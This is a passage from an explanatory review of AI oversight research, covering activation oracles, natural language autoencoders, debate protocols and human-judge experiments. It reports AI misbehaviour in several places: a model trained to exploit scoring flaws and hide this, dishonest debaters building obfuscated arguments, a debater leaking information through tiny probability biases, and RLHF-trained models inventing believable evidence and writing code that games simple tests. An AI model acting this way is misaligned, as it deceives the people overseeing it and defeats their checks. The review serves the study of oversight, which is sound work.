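Planted secrets are a good test of faithfulness because the researchers know the right answers, but there may be nobody who knows the right answers about something a model has learned by itself. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often guessed wrong, and they had not trained the oracles to express doubt.

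Oracles' answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that this was true of about half the free-text answers one set of oracles gave on safety tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improved the training, which raised a score for concrete answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is chance. At first, the oracle also invented more details, because it was making more claims that could be wrong. Newer oracles can also read more of the target. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes in activations from every layer.

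### From activations to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a describer without knowing any right answers. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. A *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h and writes a few short passages about it. A *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to recover the vector. If its attempt is ĥ and the average activation is h̄, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

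FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. On three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the passages to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. To check whether the passages contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the passages' ordinary meaning.

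The researchers also tested whether the explanations matched what the model went on to do. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then turned the original and edited explanations back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

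In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed a reward for even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and adding the difference between the two versions made the model give odd numbers more often.

The most direct evidence on ELK comes from an audit of a model that was trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the verbaliser's explanations sometimes found the root cause without seeing any of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it already had the same knowledge in its weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find out what the model is hiding, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that each explanation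 describes the activation it was given.

Many of the explanations' individual claims are false. For Opus 4.6, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* found that 64% of claims about a text's themes were right, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Anyone can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check.

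### When false descriptions fit

The same post describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately started a system on false summaries. They asked Claude to write nonsense related to each text and trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on it. After full training, this system scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one that had started normally, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

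This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on descriptions of the last word scored 0.67. The target was also a small model, and the normal system was already very inaccurate, so the result may not carry over to larger models. But it is a real example of the snow detector problem, because two sets of descriptions fit almost equally well and one was nearly all false.

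*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a general reason why this can happen. Suppose an explanation mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about the decision could be false without lowering the score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well a reconstructor could tell such descriptions apart. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this could be close to chance. The test also relies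 on the original explanation being true. These explanations contain many errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and the result is only a rough measure of how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

### Explanations that people have to use

A commenter asked Barnes how imitative generalization differs from training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, and penalizing it for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would force the oracle's explanation to match the reasoning behind its prediction, whereas in imitative generalization people have to make the prediction from Z.

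An activation oracle's answer explains the target model's prediction but has no effect on it. Natural language autoencoders come closer to what Barnes wants, since the reconstructor has to use the text. But the reconstructor is a network, so it can learn that a certain false statement about a book tends to go with texts about exercise. The model f, however, has to imitate a person, who would take the statement at face value.

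This protection is weaker for a labelled network than for a text. People can label every photograph in D by reading the final neuron, without looking at the notes on ears and tails, so swapping those two notes would not change any prediction. The data test only the labels people need to predict the known answers. In the vault, people can forecast the footage by running the network, so they may never need the label for the diamond.

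### Choosing between rival labels

Researchers can test such a label by changing the part it describes and checking whether the output changes as it should if the label is correct. Šekrst and Geld recommend this test and give an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the first feature had represented only large cities, they would have had no reason to expect that answer.

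People could test the supposed husky detector in a similar way by editing a photograph to put a greyhound on snow. Although D contains no such picture, they would know that the edited one doesn't show a husky.

These tests can't distinguish between labels that predict the same results. Explanations of Opus 4.6's activations often suggested that the model suspected a test, even when it never wrote this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such explanations were more common in tests than in real use, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. Steering the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested also had the expected effect. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the results would have been the same if the activations only represented how artificial a prompt looked. They also note that tracing even one answer this way takes a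 lot of human work.

Other checks take less effort but are less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Denamganaï proposes testing and training these systems against close alternative explanations that differ in one claim. That works when someone can tell from the conversation which version is true. For claims about what the model believes or intends, someone would first have to solve the ELK problem to know which version to reward.

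If two labels pass every test that people can run, people can choose between them only by using the human prior. For example, one part of the vault's network might be labelled either "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "a person watching would think the diamond is on the pedestal". People can use a staged theft to distinguish these labels only if they understand how the theft works, as with the direct translator and the human simulator.

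## How debate lets a person use knowledge they cannot read

When Z is too large for anyone to read, Christiano would have two AI systems debate what to predict about a question x if everything in Z is true. Each can quote short passages from Z, and the judge reads only the parts they disagree about.

The model f then learns to predict the verdict a judge would reach after such a debate, instead of the answer a person would give after reading Z. People use debate again when they apply the finished Z to new questions. A flaw in the debates could therefore affect both which Z the search selects and what people conclude from it.

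### A debate about the vault

Suppose the SmartVault's camera shows the diamond on its pedestal after a long, complicated sequence of actions. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, debate whether the picture is genuine. Z includes a library of facts about memory chips.

Alice says the picture is fake, because the actions changed the camera's memory and the camera is now repeating an old frame. Bob answers that none of the actions wrote anything to that part of the memory. Alice quotes a sentence from Z: reading one row of such a chip more than 50,000 times between refreshes can change the row next to it. She points out that the actions read the neighbouring row 80,000 times. Bob accepts both points but says the chip refreshed itself halfway through, so the count never passed 40,000. Alice replies that the refresh came after the last read. The judge opens the chip's log, finds the last read at 3:02:06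 and the refresh at 3:02:07, and decides for Alice.

The judge had to compare two times correctly and did not need to know why reading one row affects another. But the verdict also depends on every claim Bob did not challenge, such as the claim that the changed row stores the picture. If that claim was false and Bob missed it, the verdict was wrong even though the judge compared the times correctly.

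### The recursive rules

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the rules they had arrived at by 2020. A debater supports an answer with several smaller claims. The opponent objects to one of them, which becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The opponent can also object that the smaller claims don't support the answer even if they are all true. Cross-examination stops debaters from changing what they meant by an earlier statement.

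These rules can greatly reduce the judge's work. If every claim splits into two, 40 rounds can lead to any of about a trillion final claims, and the judge has to check only one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a yes-or-no question about n bits of information, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits of the transcript proportional to log n. This result limits only how much the judge has to read, and the debaters may have to do far more work.

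Debaters often cannot write out the whole argument in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer by a short computation, but a version that people can check may be far too long to produce. The debaters therefore use the short computation to find the few parts of the long version that matter.

This works only if the argument for a false claim always has a flaw and the honest debater can find it. The first condition holds because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. The second depends on the debater's ability. Early proofs guaranteed that ability by assuming unlimited computing power, but a real debater has to choose the half with the flaw 40 times in a row. If it guessed each time, it would reach a false final claim in only about one in a trillion debates.

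The judge has to get the final claim right, including when it is about whether one statement supports another. Finding a flaw doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise it as one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also makes this point.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested the rules by having people debate physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*, and they had no fix for it.

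They show how to build one in formal logic. Let F be a false claim that Alice wants to defend, such as "the picture is genuine". Alice picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has an even chance of being true. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, Alice's second claim is false if A is true, and her first claim is false if A is false.

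When Bob asks for support, Alice picks two more uncertain statements, B and C, and replaces the two claims with four:

1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together prove A, and claims 3 and 4 prove that F follows from A. The four claims therefore prove F, but exactly one of them is false.

| A is | The other statement | False claim |
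|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1 |
| False | B is false | 2 |
| True | C is true | 3 |
| True | C is false | 4 |

If the debaters know nothing about A, B and C, each of the four claims has a 75% chance of being true. Alice can keep splitting. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, and exactly one is still false. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows there is a flaw, but he can only guess where it is, and Alice wins 1,023 times out of 1,024.

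So many nested "ifs" might make a judge suspicious, but the physics arguments looked more natural. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. An honest debater might make the same kinds of claims.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on almost every step. A dishonest opponent can then say that one of the steps must be wrong without saying which. To the judge, an honest argument with every step correct looks much like a dishonest one with almost every step correct. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly worked out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably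 too much to ask.

They concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They doubted that arguments of either kind could justify many important decisions.

This was one reason they were interested in imitative generalization. If Z records which ideas have worked, as in Barnes's example of energy and forces, a debater can quote Z instead of building an enormous argument from simpler principles. In the vault debate, Alice needed only one sentence about memory chips and didn't have to explain the underlying physics.

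Shorter arguments make flaws harder to hide, but obfuscation is still possible. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that nothing in Z suggests the actions could affect the memory, then divides the library into a thousand sections and makes the same claim about each. An honest opponent that knows the relevant passage can point to its section. But if the opponent has only a sense, learned from data, that such actions are dangerous, it may have to guess which section to choose.

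### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026) gives the second debater an easier job. Bob, now called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is, instead of finding the false one. Alice, the *prover*, tries to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues first released the protocol in 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026.

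A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or says that it is about right.
3. Alice splits the question into smaller ones, whose answers settle the original question by a rule that both sides know.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller questions. Under the rule, these imply a new probability for the original question.
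5. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses that amount.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with the probability Bob has just given for it.
7. In the last round, the judge answers the question. Alice wins or loses the difference between Bob's probability and the judge's answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

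Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches Alice's answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten smaller claims, all of which would have to be true for the main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Bob needs to add this because, if the ten claims were independent, they would all be true about 35% of the time, which would contradict Bob's view that the main claim is false.

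Alice now picks one of the ten and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the judge finds the claim true and Alice earns 0.1. The other time, the judge finds it false and Alice loses 0.9. On average Alice earns nothing, and would also earn nothing by betting that 90% is too high. Under the older rules, Alice would have won nine out of ten of these debates.

The judge has to answer the last question correctly. The proofs use the judge's answers as the standard of truth, so they don't account for the judge's mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they hope future protocols will address.

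The result also proves only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training would find one. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob keeps her from earning much reward on average by lying, however hard the smaller questions are. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller questions in each split. With ten questions, this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

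### Why honest arguments have to be stable

For the protocol to work, an honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up. The argument also has to be *stable*, which means that small errors in the parts cannot cause a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

If each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

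The errors may be related. The earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem.

For example, suppose that Z contains 12 test reports on the camera's memory chip. The debaters agree to count the chip as vulnerable if more than half of the reports are sound and list it as vulnerable. Eight reports meet this standard, so two of the eight would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If those two were picked at random, each of the eight would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 4. Now suppose that the chip counts as vulnerable only if all 12 reports list it as vulnerable, and all 12 do. One wrong report would then be enough to change the conclusion. If it were picked at random, each report would have a one in 12 chance of being wrong, so ρ would be 12.

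Now suppose that Alice truthfully says the chip is vulnerable, and Bob gives this a probability of only 20%. Alice bets that this is too low and presents the 12 reports. Bob can admit that the eight reports are sound, and then the implied probability rises to 100% and Alice wins the bet. If Bob sticks to 20% instead, he has to give at least one of the sound reports a probability of 80% or less. Alice picks that report, bets that its probability is too low, and wins when the judge finds the report sound.

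The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, so that Bob loses more by being caught late than he gained from all his earlier lies. With one split and ρ equal to 4, the opening reward has a weight of 1/16, the bet on the split 1/4, and the bet on the judge's answer 1. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If Bob starts at 20%, Alice earns 0.0125 on average from the opening and at least 0.2 from the bets, so lying leaves Bob at least 0.15 worse off.

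This fails if the honest argument has a thousand steps, all of which must be correct. Bob can deny the conclusion completely while doubting each step by only 0.1%. Alice has little to gain by exposing so small an error. The debate then looks the same as one in which Alice is hiding a false step, so the protocol rejects the true argument as well as the false one.

The honest prover needs stability to win, but the proof that lying earns a low average reward doesn't rely on it. Bob can keep that reward low however unstable a dishonest Alice's argument is. Without stability, people therefore miss true answers but don't start accepting false ones. In the vault, this is safe only if people treat a failed argument as a reason to reject a plan, so Alice should have to prove that the diamond will still be there. If it had to prove theft instead, people might take a failed proof as evidence of safety.

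Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when people's judgments are imprecise. They compare it with code review, where a programmer can provide enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. For mathematics, where every step matters, they suggest proofs that a computer can check. But many of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied also depended on almost every step, so those arguments would probably be unstable unless someone found versions that relied less on each step. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

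### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers the same kinds of problems. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and they repeat the process on that part. The judge answers the last question, and Alice loses if her answer is different.

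Suppose Alice says that eight of the 12 chip reports are sound and show that the chip is vulnerable, but the conclusion is false. Then at most six reports meet the standard, so at least two of Alice's eight do not. If Bob picks one of the eight at random, the chance that it fails the standard is at least one in four, or 1/ρ with ρ = 4. If Alice claims only seven such reports, a single mistake could change the conclusion, and ρ is 7. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice would lose with this second claim before anyone opened a report.

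Bob therefore only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, and doesn't need to know anything about chips or which reports are false.

After d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the chance is at least one in 64, so 293 debates would be enough for a 99% chance of catching it. If each split has 12 parts, checking everything would mean judging 1,728 final claims.

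This guarantee applies to every individual question, while the earlier one was an average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which Li and colleagues say makes training harder. They also prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions can do much better. On a problem whose best argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, any such protocol needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ. To improve on this, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

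The judge must answer the final question correctly and also be able to verify the rule for combining the parts. If people accept 12 reports on an older chip as conclusive evidence about the vault's chip, they could reach a false conclusion even if every answer about the reports is honest.

The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and repeated debates make this assumption more important. If Alice's claim is true but the judge gets one final question in 100 wrong, Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. A single loss would then no longer be enough reason to reject a claim. People could instead compare how often claims lose, but that would be difficult because a false claim might lose only one debate in 64.

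### Including the person's mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for human error. In its protocol, one language model defends a claim without an opposing model. A person asks for details, checks them, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

The guarantee uses two error rates. The false-pass rate, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The checking error rate is the highest chance that the person carries out a check incorrectly. If c is one minus this rate, the chance that a false claim passes the check in practice is at most

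q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual chance stays below δ however the model adapts its answers. They also prove that, given enough time, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

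In one example, a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before talking to the model, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The organiser then picks requirements at random and checks the schedule against the records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it. The model's output can't lower this chance, because the model doesn't control which requirements are picked or what the records contain.

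Suppose each check of a stronger kind has a 25% chance of exposing a false claim. This could happen if people picked at random from hundreds of reports in the same proportions as the 12 on the memory chip. Suppose also that δ is 5% and that the model always answers adequately.

| Checks done correctly | Passes needed | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 | 90% |
| 98% | 11 | 80% |
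| 90% | 12 | 28% |

When the person is less careful, the number of checks hardly changes, but the guarantee for true claims gets much weaker, because a true claim has to pass every check and the person can make a mistake on any of them.

Splitting the work into easier checks may help if people do them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices directly exposes any error if done correctly, but if people succeed only 93.8% of the time, they might accept a false answer the other 6.2%. Five simpler random checks reduce this to 3.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and under a more favourable assumption the direct method's error rate also falls below 5%. The study's simulations used language models in both roles, so they do not measure how often people make mistakes.

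The person has to do each check at least as reliably as c specifies, even when the model is trying to confuse them. Somebody also has to justify both error rates in advance. The organiser can do this for the false-pass rate because the list of requirements is complete, but the vault's operator may have no complete list of ways to tamper with the camera. If the known ways do not include the effect in the memory chip, the claim that nobody has tampered with the camera could pass every check. A good Z might supply the missing item, but then the guarantee depends on Z being complete.

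Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal work on debate treats human judgments as *defining* what is correct. Their own protocol instead compares people's answers with an independent fact, such as whether two sessions overlap. This lets them determine how much a mistake matters, but only for claims that have a definite answer and can be checked by a method of known power.

### Honest debates that steer the judge

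A debate can lead the judge to a correct verdict and still influence what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Without saying anything false, a debater could prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that subtly suggests the cause was poor maintenance, even though nobody asked about the cause.

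They measure the effect with an earlier protocol that accounts for people giving different answers to the same question. Alice works through a long computation and reports a probability for each next result. Bob can stop the debate and claim that one of her probabilities is inaccurate. The judge then answers the disputed question many times, and Alice loses if the average answer is too far from the probability she reported.

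Here individual answers may vary, but their average has to be right to within a small tolerance. In the easiest case the theorems cover, the tolerance is one in 600, and the judge would have to answer about 20 million times. In practice, a model that imitates people would have to supply the answers, so the result would also depend on how accurately the model imitated them.

Alice can use the tolerance to send a signal. Suppose she raises every probability slightly if the bridge had poor maintenance and lowers it slightly if it did not. If each change is less than one part in 2,400, she wins almost as often as before. But the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of each change's size, until the transcript reveals the hidden fact.

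At one part in 2,400, this would take millions of rounds, ignoring constant factors, so the leak is slow in this model. Choosing which evidence to present could influence a person much faster, but Holland and colleagues did not model how people interpret arguments.

A partial solution is to let Bob challenge a consistent bias over many rounds, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. Looking back over 256 rounds is enough to catch a change of one part in 2,400. A debater who biases reports this way then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching smaller changes requires a longer window and more work for the judge, and the method addresses only this way of sending a signal.

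Selective evidence matters especially in debates over Z, because the judge sees only the passages the debaters choose. In the vault debate, Alice could prove that the picture is fake using only evidence that also makes one of the guards look guilty. Bob would gain nothing by defending the guard, since the question was about the picture. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also come to suspect the guard without hearing the other side.

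## What experiments show about people judging with AI help

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the last question correctly, so experiments are needed to measure how often people do. In the usual experiment, experts argue over two possible answers, and researchers count how many judges choose the right one. Most researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for one of the answers. The expert defends the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a worst-case version of training a model on people's approval.

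### Judges who could not see the text

In the earliest experiments, reading one argument for each answer did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and that did not help either.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result, using longer debates between people. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges began with almost no idea which answer was right. They chose correctly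 in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies.

The judges also gave probabilities, which differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Even in debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, although skill would help the dishonest side too.

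When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made their models more convincing by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the best 21. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. When judges only read a debate's transcript, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

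Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using a language model as judge. The judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasion helped the right answer more than the wrong one, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

### A missing text and a missing idea

The judges in these experiments were as intelligent as the human debaters and could have understood any sentence in the story, but they hadn't read it. If the question was why a captain turned back, for example, a debater could quote the line where the captain notices the fuel gauge, and the judge would then know what the debater knew.

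A quotation helps people much less when they lack the ideas needed to understand it. In the SmartVault example, the judge might see a genuine page of equations about charge leaking between memory cells and still not know whether they mean the picture is fake. Software that confirms a debater copied a passage correctly can't confirm that the debater's conclusion follows from it.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason better than people, not just have more information. They also say that their results depend on verified quotes, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent another story. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and call hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability, because a clever enough falsehood can mislead even a judge who has all the facts.

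Still, the hidden-text experiments closely resemble a debate over a Z that is too long to read. Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so people can evidently make good use of a small sample. The results are weaker evidence about a Z that is too strange to understand, because novelists write for ordinary readers, while a search for a Z that predicts memory chips might produce something much harder to follow.

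### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories were fiction, so judges had no prior opinion about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, took part in three rounds of discussion, and answered again.

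Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate and fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, reaching 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the consultancy results, a single consultant often changed judges' minds, and did so only somewhat more often when the consultant was right. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant correctly opposed them, while judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant wrongly opposed them.

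Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where lower is better. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people without expertise in these subjects, each of whom judged only one case. In each of the five experimental conditions, about half the judges started from a false general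 belief.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would also have raised accuracy by almost nine points. With only about a hundred people per condition, the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

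| Study | What the judge lacked | Before help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise and sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in all four studies, so it is fairly likely that an opponent helps. But the improvement over people's unaided answers was about 30 points when the researchers hid a story from the judges, and only seven and 16 points when they did not. The subjects and judges also differed, so hiding the story may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results fit the idea that much of the benefit in the early experiments came from showing judges sentences they had not read.

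Judges' confidence was also a weaker guide to their accuracy when there was no hidden text. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from their debate and group-discussion conditions, who were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of cases. When Khan and colleagues kept only the more confident verdicts, 94% were right, and these made up more than twice as large a share of cases.

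Combining several people's verdicts may help. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote within groups of judges, weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve their individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Wrong answers that learn to convince

In most of these experiments, the developers had not trained the models to win the judge's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's approval.

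Researchers trained small language models to answer reading questions and solve programming problems, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. For reading, the stand-in was a model trained to imitate people's ratings. For programming, it was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers the models gave before and after training.

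Training hardly improved the answers, but people approved of them more often. The share of wrong reading answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong reading answers with complete confidence. The trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests people wrote.

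Here the evaluators could see the text, but they had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, enough to read about 750 words at 250 words a minute. Programmers had ten minutes per problem. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but nobody tested this.

Another team, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), later inspected the training code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. The model being trained often had no way to find the right answer, and nothing checked whether its answer was right, so it could learn little more than how to sound right.

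Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading rewards, using a newer model, giving both models the full story, and having the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut off part of the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the training for the other reading reward, or the programming experiment, in which the code had also truncated about a third of the problems.

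This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. The finding about the human evaluators still stands, since they did accept those wrong answers much more often. But neither team tested the case that matters most for ELK, in which the model has information its grader lacks. The model and grader both lacked the story in the original experiment and both had it in the corrected one.

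There is some evidence that AI explanations can mislead people without such training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

### Language models as judges

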